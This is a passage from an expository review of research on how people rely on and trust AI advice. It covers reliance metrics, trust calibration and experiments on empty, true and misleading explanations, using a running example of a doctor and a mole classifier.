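That slight preference is costly, because the classifier is right in three-quarters of the disagreements. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold for someone with her sensitivity is

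c = ln(10/30) / 0.78 ≈ −1.41

With this threshold, she would accept about 96% of the right labels and 85% of the wrong ones when she disagreed with the classifier. She would finish with about 80.5 right answers, hardly more than the 80 she would get by accepting every label. She can somewhat tell right labels from wrong ones, but not well enough to improve much on the classifier.

The formulas give no finite value for people who accept all of the right outputs or all of the wrong ones, because z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to each count and one case to each total. This correction can mislead when there are many more right outputs than wrong ones. Someone who accepted all 100 labels would get a d′ of about 0.52, despite showing no ability to tell right labels from wrong ones.

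### The same accuracy from different behaviour

Many studies report only how accurate people's final decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues divide this accuracy into two parts:

final accuracy = right outputs accepted + wrong outputs overridden

Each part is a percentage of all cases, so the doctor's total is 68% + 7% = 75%. Now suppose researchers try two kinds of explanation with her. One persuades her to accept every label, and the other helps her recognise when the classifier is wrong.

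| | Agreement | Over-reliance | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81% | 65% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 75% |
| First explanation | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80% |
| Second explanation | 80% | 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 80% |

Both explanations raise her accuracy by five points, so a study that measured only accuracy would rate them equally. But after the first, she follows the classifier every time, so her own judgment adds nothing, and if an update made the classifier worse, her accuracy would fall just as far. The second helps her judge the classifier's labels better, though she still misses ten chances to correct herself.

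The agreement rate alone would also be misleading, because the second explanation barely changes it. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report both how much people rely on an AI and how good their decisions are.

Explanations can raise a score for appropriate reliance without helping people distinguish right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when its advice was split into parts. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference either. The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped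 people tell right advice from wrong.

### Too little reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

The doctor does worse than the classifier, which suggests she should rely on it more, but she also accepts 65% of its wrong labels, which suggests she should rely on it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same apparent contradiction in published research. It resolves the contradiction by separating how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it.

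They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. For the doctor, this is 21/40, or 52.5%. They compare it with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the better one. In their terms, a person over-relies if their reliance level is higher than the ideal one, whereas over-reliance usually means accepting wrong outputs.

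Four results matter for the comparison. If we suppose that the ideal decision-maker can tell exactly who is right about each mole, they are as follows:

- **Baseline:** the better of always following the doctor and always following the classifier, which gives 80 right answers.
- **Benchmark:** the result of the ideal decision-maker, who follows the classifier in 30 disagreements and the doctor in ten, and gets 90 right.
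- **Constrained benchmark:** the result of an ideal decision-maker who may follow the classifier in only 21 disagreements, as the doctor did, but picks the best 21. This gives 50 + 21 + 10 = 81.
- **Actual result:** the doctor's 75.

Guo and colleagues then calculate two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual result) / (benchmark − baseline)

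The doctor's reliance loss is 9/10 = 0.9 and her discrimination loss is 6/10 = 0.6. Both are divided by 10, the most that combining the doctor and the classifier could add to the better of the two. Her losses add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline. She relies on the classifier too little, at 52.5% against an ideal of 75%, even though she accepted 13 of its 20 wrong labels.

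An advantage of measuring losses in right answers is that harmless differences in reliance don't affect the score. If the doctor and the classifier both did no better than chance, it would not matter how often she followed it. A score that only compared her reliance level with an ideal one could still indicate a serious problem.

The results depend on how much the ideal decision-maker can know. Suppose the visible features of the moles divide the 40 disagreements into only two groups. The classifier is right in 26 of the 28 cases in the first group, and the doctor is right in eight of the 12 cases in the second. The best policy is then to follow the classifier in the first group and the doctor in the second, which gives 84 right answers instead of 90. Some of the errors counted against the doctor were therefore unavoidable.

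Researchers rarely know how much a case's features reveal about the correct answer, so Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. The upper bound treats each case as unique, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the answers. The lower bound groups similar cases and uses the best policy for each group. Guo and colleagues relied mainly on the upper bound, but checked that the lower bound supported the same conclusions.

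How the loss divides in two also depends on which problem one corrects first, and neither order is wrong. Guo and colleagues keep the doctor's reliance level fixed and give her perfect discrimination, so poor discrimination accounts for six of the 15 right answers she loses. If we keep her discrimination fixed and give her the best threshold, she gains about 5.5 right answers, and poor discrimination accounts for the other 9.5. Guo and colleagues concede that, in practice, trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

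### Three experiments scored again

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one, from 2019, Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker using both their judgments and the AI's would barely have outperformed the AI alone. People who saw a heatmap of important words and people who saw the AI's accuracy had similar reliance losses, but those who saw its accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss.

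Bansal and colleagues (2021) used an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI help answered more law-school admission questions correctly than either people or the AI did alone. Explanations did not improve on this, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did rely on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so telling them to trust the AI less would not have fixed the main problem. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

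In the third experiment, also from 2021, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own first. Predicting first reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss. This supports the concern that making an initial decision changes how people respond to advice.

Guo and colleagues assume that an explanation contains no information beyond what the case and the AI's output already reveal, so an ideal decision-maker would not need one. An explanation can still help real people, who do not use all the information in front of them. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should include information about where an AI tends to be right and wrong, instead of only describing how it reaches its outputs.

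The method assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where people often settle somewhere in between. It also does not show why discrimination is poor. The doctor may misjudge whether the classifier is right or whether she is right herself, and these problems need different remedies.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on which of these scores to use. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, which counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues and looked at cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on a person was beneficial or harmful.

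The same behaviour has different names in the three views. Suppose the doctor is wrong, the classifier is right, and she switches to its label. This is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance for Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. If the doctor and the classifier are both wrong and she keeps her answer, this is over-reliance in the traditional view, while Schemmer and colleagues do not count it.

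Studies may use the same name for different calculations, so comparing their rates alone can be misleading. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. By this formula, the doctor's over-reliance is 3/40, or 7.5%, instead of 65%. Their formula for under-reliance also divides by initial disagreements, which gives her 12/40, or 30%, instead of 15%.

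Tasks with more than two possible answers create a further problem, because a person may reject an AI's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one. In Raees and Papangelis's version of the traditional view, this counts as over-reliance because both the advice and the final answer are wrong, even though the person did not follow the advice.

Sixteen of the 22 studies reported final accuracy, the most common measure. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so researchers paid less attention to good advice that people ignored. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Seven studies found that the methods they tested improved appropriate reliance, five found that they worsened it, and six found no clear effect. Some of this disagreement may come from the scores rather than the methods.

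Most of the scores also assume that each case has one right answer and that people either accept or reject the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis note that these assumptions often do not hold for generative AI. A language model's answer to a medical question may contain four sound statements and one dangerous one, and a careful user will accept only the sound ones. Researchers could score each statement separately, but they would have to decide how much each one matters.

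### Comparing trust ratings with accuracy

The scores above measure behaviour. To score the attitude, researchers can use the same kind of subtraction as the designers of *CRiDiT*, with observed accuracy as the measure of trustworthiness:

calibration gap = trust rating − observed accuracy

Ventura and colleagues used this kind of comparison in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, an experiment with 418 adults in the United Kingdom.

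Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions with the output of a real classifier. The output included a melanoma score, a saliency map, and a reliability score indicating how closely the image resembled those the classifier had learned from. For each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the prediction's trustworthiness and their trust in it, and to estimate its accuracy. Before and after the task, they also filled in a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system. Participants who estimated accuracy best could win a small bonus, but their trust ratings did not affect their pay.

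Ventura and colleagues varied two things. One was the introduction to the system, or onboarding, which had five versions:

1. No example predictions.
2. Two examples in which the classifier was confident.
3. Two examples in which it was unconfident.
4. One example of each kind.
5. One example of each kind, plus a warning that small changes to an image, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction.

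The other was the set of 15 cases. Each of the five sets had a different mixture of right and wrong predictions, so the accuracy participants saw depended on their set. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of performance, including the classifier's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the cases the participant had seen, and its recall, which is the share of melanomas it detected.

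Participants barely distinguished between the three ratings. Trust correlated with trustworthiness at 0.93 and with estimated accuracy at 0.87, and trustworthiness correlated with estimated accuracy at 0.91. Ventura and colleagues therefore combined trust and trustworthiness into one rating. Participants may have used all three sliders to rate how good the prediction was. If so, the trust slider mostly measured cognitive trust, and perhaps only a belief about accuracy.

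Surprisingly, participants who received the warning about limitations rated their trust slightly higher, by about six points on average, than those who saw no examples. Perhaps the warning made the developers seem honest, or perhaps the extra information made the system seem more familiar. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the group with the warning had also seen two examples.

The warning's effect on calibration was inconsistent. These two groups differed significantly in the calibration of case-by-case trust on three of the six performance measures, and in the calibration of accuracy estimates on four. The questionnaire showed no difference once the analysis accounted for factors such as people's general readiness to trust AI. On average, onboarding explained only about 3% of the variation in the calibration of people's case-by-case ratings. The paper's abstract calls the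 warning's effect reliable, but its discussion calls it inconsistent, which fits these results better.

Ventura and colleagues also expected people to become better calibrated as they saw more cases, but found no evidence of this. Trust fell slightly over the 15 cases, by about 0.2 points per case, and this change was no longer significant once the analysis included onboarding. They could not reliably estimate how calibration changed, so the experiment does not show that it stayed the same. Participants had learned a short rule for recognising melanomas, but they never learned which predictions were correct, so they had little chance to discover that they trusted the classifier too much or too little.

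### What the distance means

The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of people's trust, but only about 6% of the variation in trust itself. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. The 6% is some evidence for this, but the 31% is not, because the calibration gap is the trust rating minus the classifier's accuracy. Suppose every participant gives a trust rating of 70. If the classifier is right about 8, 10 or 12 of the 15 cases, the gaps are about +17, +3 and −10. The set of cases then explains all the variation in calibration, even though trust doesn't vary.

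Trust ratings and accuracy have different units even when both are scored from 0 to 100. An accuracy of 70% means that the classifier gets 70 of every 100 cases right, but a trust rating of 70 has no fixed meaning. One person may give that rating to a classifier they think is right 70% of the time. Another may think the classifier is right 95% of the time but rate their trust at 70 because a missed melanoma could kill someone. If the classifier's accuracy is 70%, the formula treats the second person as well calibrated, although they overestimate its accuracy by 25 points.

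Trust ratings and accuracy estimates can give different calibration gaps even though they are strongly correlated. If everyone's trust rating were exactly 20 points below their accuracy estimate, the two would correlate perfectly, but the gaps calculated from them would differ by 20 points.

The gap also depends on how researchers convert questionnaire scores to a scale from 0 to 100. An average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 72.5 if a 1 counts as 0, but 78 if they divide it by 5. The first method is more sensible because it uses the whole range.

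The gap also depends on which measure of performance researchers choose. Suppose five of the 15 lesions are melanomas. The classifier detects four of them but raises a false alarm for four of the ten harmless lesions. Its accuracy is 67%, its recall is 80%, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 50%. A trust rating of 67 is then calibrated if researchers compare it with accuracy, 13 points too low if they use recall, and 17 points too high if they use precision. A patient who mainly fears a missed melanoma has good reason to care most about recall.

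Even with the right measure, 15 cases are too few to show how good a classifier is. One that is right 80% of the time will get ten or fewer of 15 cases right about one time in six. Someone who knows its true accuracy and rates it 80 would then seem to trust it at least 13 points too much. Comparing people's ratings with the cases they saw makes sense for testing whether they learned from those cases. The system's accuracy over many more cases is a better standard for testing whether they trust it correctly.

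Averages can also hide discrimination, which is how well a participant tells right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose the classifier is right about ten of the 15 lesions. One participant rates every prediction at 70, while another rates the ten right predictions at 95 and the five wrong ones at 20. Both have an average rating of 70 and a calibration gap of about 3 points, but only the second knows which predictions to doubt. Researchers who collect a rating for every case can measure discrimination by comparing the ratings for right and wrong predictions.

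The easiest way to compare trust with performance is to ask people for an estimate in the same unit as the actual result, such as how many of the next 100 lesions the classifier will label correctly. If someone says 90 and the classifier labels 80 correctly, the estimate is ten too high. This measures a belief about accuracy, which is only part of trust. A separate trust rating can cover the rest. That rating has no correct value, but researchers can still use Jacovi and colleagues' test to check whether it changes with the classifier's quality.

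## Whether explanations raise trust

Developers often add explanations to a system hoping that people will trust it more. Explanations can raise trust in at least four ways, some of which work even if the explanation is empty or false.

Suppose the mole classifier displays the sentence "The border is regular and the colour is even" under the label "benign". The doctor may trust the label more because the sentence describes a sensible way to judge moles, which is evidence about what Lee and See call process. She may check the label against the sentence by looking again at whether the border is regular. The label may seem more convincing because the sentence is easy to read and sounds like something a dermatologist would write, an effect psychologists call fluency. Or she may hardly read the sentence and take its presence as a sign that competent people built the classifier.

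A sound explanation of a good system could raise her trust in all four ways, so a rise in trust alone would not show which of them mattered. Researchers can separate them by using empty and false explanations. An empty explanation might be "benign, because the algorithm analysed the picture". A false one might describe the mole's border when the program actually responded to the lighting.

| Why trust might rise | If the explanation is empty | If it is false but plausible |
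|---|---|---|
| It gives evidence about how the system works | No change | Trust rises as if it were true |
| It lets the user check the output | No change | Trust falls if the user finds the mistake |
| It makes the output feel fluent | Trust rises if the text reads well | Trust rises |
| Its presence signals competence | Trust rises | Trust rises |

A doctor who checks a program's explanation by looking at the mole can catch only some false explanations. Suppose the program says it based its verdict on the mole's regular border. If the border is irregular, the doctor can see that the explanation is wrong. But if the border is regular and the program never used it, the explanation is still false, and looking at the mole again won't reveal this.

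Showing people true explanations of bad systems is also a useful test. Their trust should fall if they treat the explanation as evidence about the system, since it describes a bad method, but rise if they respond only to the presence of an explanation.

### The average of 90 studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) gives the broadest estimate of the correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Atf and Lewis searched Scopus, IEEE and Web of Science for work published between 2017 and 2024, narrowed 1,305 records to 90 studies, and combined those studies' results into one estimate through meta-analysis.

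The average correlation was 0.196 in a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies, and 0.204 in a fixed-effect model, which assumes it is the same in all of them. The paper calls the relationship moderate in its abstract and weak in its body. Both words are defensible, since by a common convention a correlation of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

A correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment where half the participants see an explanation, it corresponds to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two halves. If we picked one person from each half at random, the one who had seen the explanation would report more trust about 61% of the time. By comparison, McGrath and colleagues found differences of 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations between people who read about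 good and bad systems.

The studies' results varied considerably. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78.3%, which means that chance would explain only about a fifth of the variation. They estimate that the true correlations between explainability and trust have a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. The relationship may therefore be close to zero in some settings and much stronger in others.

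Researchers usually try to account for such differences by testing moderators, such as the type of explanation, the users' expertise or the risk involved. Atf and Lewis report no moderator analysis, so their average does not show when explanations matter more. It also combines different ways of measuring trust. They excluded qualitative studies without statistics but report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust qualitatively, which makes it hard to tell what they averaged.

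When people rate both how understandable a system is and how much they trust it, a correlation between the ratings does not show that explanations caused the trust. People who like the system may rate it highly on both.

Even if explanations do cause the increase in trust, the average does not show whether the systems deserved it. Suppose half the studies in a set use a good classifier and half use a bad one. Ideal explanations would raise trust in the good classifier and lower it in the bad one. If the correlations were 0.4 and −0.4, they would average zero. Explanations that merely reassured people might produce a correlation of 0.2 for both classifiers, so they would look better than the ideal explanations in a meta-analysis like this one.

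A larger review, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, reached a more cautious conclusion in its preliminary results from 229 experimental studies with human participants. Most of the studies measured trust by self-report, few used standardised scales, and the evidence was too fragmented to determine whether explanations work in general. We therefore need experiments that vary the content of explanations to learn how they affect trust.

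### Explanations without content

In a psychology experiment, Langer and colleagues asked 120 people at a library copy machine to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing. Langer and colleagues called such information placebic, after the placebo pills used in drug trials.

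In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same thing happens with software. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Ten saw real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and nutrients and how certain it was.

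Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations also agreed that the explanations made the algorithm easier to understand. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

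These results fit the idea that an explanation's mere presence raises trust, but they are weak evidence for it. All the participants had a background in information technology, little was at stake, and the groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues gave only descriptive results. One of the supposedly empty explanations also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who chose the salad after reading this said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

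*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger test with 189 people. They chose the ages at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. In ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the correct ages after answering. One group saw only the ages. The second also saw empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits. The third saw the ages with real explanations, such as that this person would live long and should therefore file late to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then completed ten test scenarios without help.

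People who had seen real explanations earned larger bonuses for accuracy in the test than people who had seen empty explanations or none. Empty explanations did not improve accuracy, but people who saw them were about as satisfied with the AI as people who saw real ones. This partly agrees with the diet experiment, where people's ratings were also similar for real and empty explanations. However, people who saw empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice section than people who saw none, and we would expect them to be if any explanation were enough to raise satisfaction. The questions were also about satisfaction, and people may enjoy using an AI without trusting it.

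Other tests of empty explanations have also had mixed results. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Bingjie Liu found in 2021 that empty explanations increased trust if people thought a human had written them, but not if they thought a machine had. Pias and colleagues found in 2024 that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave an empty explanation than when it gave none. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the mere presence of text raised confidence, but its judges were language models, so this is not evidence about people.

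Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers use an empty explanation as a control, as drug trials use a placebo. This is good advice even if empty explanations turn out to have only a small effect, because a study that only compares a real explanation with none can't show whether people responded to its content.

### Text that sounds right, and claims people can check

The effect of an explanation's fluency is harder to isolate than the effect of having an explanation at all, because a well-written explanation usually has content too. Still, some findings suggest that people accept plausible text without examining it. *Adjust for Trust* summarises earlier work in which people believed long written explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI saw written explanations for suggestions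 that differed from their first choice. They switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. We would expect a larger difference if they had been using the explanations to check the suggestions.

Experiments with language models also suggest that explanations raise trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested an AI that was right half the time. People judged 66.0% of its answers correct when it argued for them, compared with 57.3% when it gave only the answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with an AI slightly more often when they saw its reasoning, whether the reasoning was brief or extensive, and the length made no difference.

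An explanation can help people check an output only if they have something to compare the explanation with. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to differ for the output to change. For example, a classifier might have labelled a mole "melanoma" if the mole had been wider. Explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not increase it significantly. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid important features of the case, perhaps because participants could no longer compare the explanation with the case. However, all the groups already relied on the AI in most of these scenarios, which left less room for an increase.

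People may also check an AI's claims because they already distrust it. In *Show me the evidence*, participants who trusted the AI more looked less at the evidence behind its claims (a correlation of −0.29), although they used its explanations slightly more. Someone who trusts the system may therefore read its explanation as a reason to agree, without testing it.

### A false explanation of a biased model

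The clearest evidence that an explanation's content matters comes from an experiment with misleading explanations. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model to help judges decide on bail by predicting whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant such a model should and should not use. The students most often wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether the defendant had previously been in jail or missed court dates.

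They then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored past jail terms and missed court dates, though its predictions were still about 83% accurate. The model consisted of if-then rules that people could read, and the explanations were if-then rules that approximated its predictions. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

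| What the students saw | Race and gender | Past jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| An explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| An explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

All three explanations gave the same prediction as the model in at least 97% of cases. They could do this without mentioning race because other facts about defendants are correlated with it. If nearly everyone in one postcode is of the same race, for example, a rule about that postcode makes nearly the same predictions as a rule about race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can be misleading even if it matches every one of a model's predictions. They told the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but the false ones still gained the students'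 trust.

The students seem to have read the rules and judged the model by them. The presence of an explanation cannot account for these results, because every explanation had the same format and matched the model's predictions about equally well, yet trust ranged from 10% to 88%. The reasons the students gave also focused on race and gender. We would want people to use explanations this way, but it is also why leaving out two facts was enough to mislead them.

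Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance. Still, people who saw the misleading explanations trusted the model far more than people who saw how it really worked. No group judged the model without seeing any rules, so the experiment does not show whether the misleading explanations raised trust above what people would have felt with no information.

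Lakkaraju and Bastani let another six students explore different explanations interactively, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but being able to ask about a missing fact could plausibly protect people from an explanation that leaves it out. *When AI Persuades* (2026) later tested misleading explanations on small groups of experts and people unfamiliar with AI. Those unfamiliar with AI continued to trust the explanations, while the experts were more sceptical.

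### How much to explain

The effect of a true explanation can depend on how much it includes and on whether people like the outcome. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people who submitted essays in an online course. Other students graded each essay, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for graders who were too harsh, too generous or inaccurate. Participants had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec knew what grades they expected.

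When the final grade appeared, one group of participants saw a single sentence describing it as the grade from their peers. A second group also read how the algorithm adjusted grades. A third group read the same text as the second and also saw the individual grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Participants then answered four questions, on whether they understood the grading, found it fair, found it accurate, and trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

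| Final grade | One sentence | Method explained | Method and individual grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| About as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Overall, the amount of explanation had no significant effect on trust, but it affected disappointed and satisfied students differently. When students got only one sentence of explanation, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the satisfied ones. When the explanation covered the method, the two groups trusted the system about equally. When students also saw the individual grades, the disappointed ones again trusted it less.

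Kizilcec concludes that designers should explain neither too little nor too much. But about 40% of the narrowing in the trust gap between satisfied and disappointed students came from satisfied students, whose scores were lower when they read about the method (3.70 instead of 4.18). He also reports no direct test of whether disappointed students trusted the system more when they read about the method than when they read only one sentence, and he acknowledges that the sample was small.

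It is also unclear why the explanation of the method helped. It gave students a real reason to trust the grades, since earlier research had found that such adjustments made peer grades about 30% more accurate. But it mentioned an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students can have understood, and some may simply have been impressed by the technical language. And because one of the four questions was about understanding, an explanation could raise the score without making anyone trust the system more.

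Kizilcec gives two possible reasons why the individual grades undid the benefit: they may have confused people, or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result. The individual grades also let students check the system. A student who expected a high grade might see that one grader gave it and another did not, which is a fair reason to doubt the process. The experiment did not measure whether the final grades were accurate, so we cannot say which level of trust was most justified.

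### When explanations lower trust

Explanations can lower trust by revealing that a system works badly. 90% of the law students who read the explanation that included race and gender would not trust the bail model. Jacovi and colleagues would call this distrust warranted, because it resulted from what the model did. If researchers judged explanations by how much they raised trust, this one would seem the worst of the three, even though it was the only one that revealed the problem.

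A fall in trust can be justified even if the system scores well in tests. Suppose a saliency map shows that the mole classifier responds to rulers. In the hospital photographs that the developers used, doctors had placed rulers beside the moles that worried them, so rulers were a good clue and the classifier was right 90% of the time. The family doctor does not photograph her patients' moles with rulers, so the classifier may do much worse for her. If she had seen only the test score, she would have trusted the classifier too much.

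But an explanation can also make people trust a system less than they should. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had people use an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or did not. People whose explanations made little sense significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, so merely providing an explanation was not enough to prevent undue distrust. Highlighting the wrong parts of a picture looks like a mistake, whereas people may not notice that a sentence about an algorithm is uninformative.

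Those participants underestimated how often the classifier had been right, but their doubts about its future accuracy might have been justified. A classifier that gets the right answer from an irrelevant part of a picture may fail when the background changes.

An explanation can also conflict with a user's mistaken beliefs. Suppose the doctor thinks that small moles are never dangerous, and the classifier labels one "melanoma" because of its irregular border. Her trust may fall even though the reason is sound. Jacovi and colleagues' intrinsic trust requires the system's reasoning to match the user's own idea of good reasoning, so it can be misplaced or wrongly withheld when that idea is mistaken.

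A strange explanation may therefore mean that the system has learned something irrelevant or that it has found a useful pattern the doctor doesn't know. She can't tell which from the saliency map alone. Developers could test the classifier on photographs with the rulers cropped out. If its accuracy dropped sharply, she would be right to trust it less. If it stayed at 90%, the classifier would rely on the rulers less than the map suggested.

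## Whether explanations of predictive models improve reliance

An explanation can raise trust and still improve people's decisions if it makes them accept right outputs more readily than wrong ones. Much of the work on explaining predictive models began with the hope that users who see a bad reason will reject the bad prediction that came with it. For example, if a saliency map shows that a mole classifier responded to a ruler in the photo, a doctor can disregard its label.

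An explanation can help a doctor decide whether to rely on a classifier only if several conditions hold. Wrong predictions must come with worse reasons than right ones. This is not guaranteed, because a classifier can respond to a relevant feature, such as a mole's irregular border, and still mislabel the mole. The doctor must look at the explanation and know enough to recognize a bad reason, such as a ruler in the photo. She also needs another way to decide once she has rejected the label. Most experiments test all these conditions at once, so when an explanation fails to help, the results seldom show which condition failed.

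People who get an AI's predictions with explanations usually do better than people who get no help, but the predictions alone may account for the improvement. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same predictions without explanations.

### Confidence scores and feature attributions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared explanations to confidence scores. In their first experiment, 72 online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 United States census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, the workers saw eight facts, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people who shared each fact earned more than $50,000. They made a prediction, saw some information from the model, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's.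 They gained five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time.

Half the participants saw the model's confidence scores. Participants who saw no scores chose the model's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw scores chose it more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when confidence was below 60%. This happened even in a version where they handed cases over to the model without seeing its prediction. The scores matched the model's accuracy well, so people who saw them relied on the model more when it was more likely to be right. But their final decisions were no more accurate than those of people who saw no scores.

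On a yes-or-no question, a low confidence score gives people little reason to reject the model's prediction, because even at 55% confidence the prediction is more likely to be right than the opposite answer. Rejecting it improves accuracy only if people know something the model doesn't, and these participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding people's marital status from the model, but this only lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 83%. When the model was very confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers left to correct.

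In the second experiment, participants saw feature attributions, drawn as bars, instead of scores. Zhang and colleagues thought the bars might reveal uncertainty, because a reader should hesitate when no fact strongly favours either answer. But participants chose the model's prediction about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, and they were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction.

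However, only nine people saw the bars, and each comparison group also had nine. An experiment this small can fail to detect a large benefit, so it provides very little evidence about explanations. The finding on confidence scores is better supported because it compares 36 people who saw scores with 36 who didn't.

### Accepting more advice without judging it better

Lai and Tan reported that explanations made people more accurate in their experiment on fake hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues scored again. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the AI in that experiment was right 87% of the time, while people on their own were right 51% of the time. They noticed that explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was so much more accurate than people, accepting more of its advice was enough to raise their accuracy.

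We can calculate how much accuracy people gain in this way. Suppose that a person answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy h and the AI answers them with accuracy a. When they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer in a share s of cases, with no idea which of them is right. Then

final accuracy = h + s(a − h)

Each time a person switches to the AI's answer, they either correct a mistake or create one. The share of cases where only the AI is right exceeds the share where only the person is right by a − h, the AI's accuracy minus the person's. If people switch in a fraction s of disagreements, regardless of who is right, their accuracy therefore rises by s(a − h). With Lai and Tan's figures, an explanation that raised s from 50% to 75% would raise final accuracy from 69% to 78%, even if people got no better at telling right advice from wrong. The same change would add nothing if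 the AI and the person were equally accurate, and would lower accuracy if the AI were worse.

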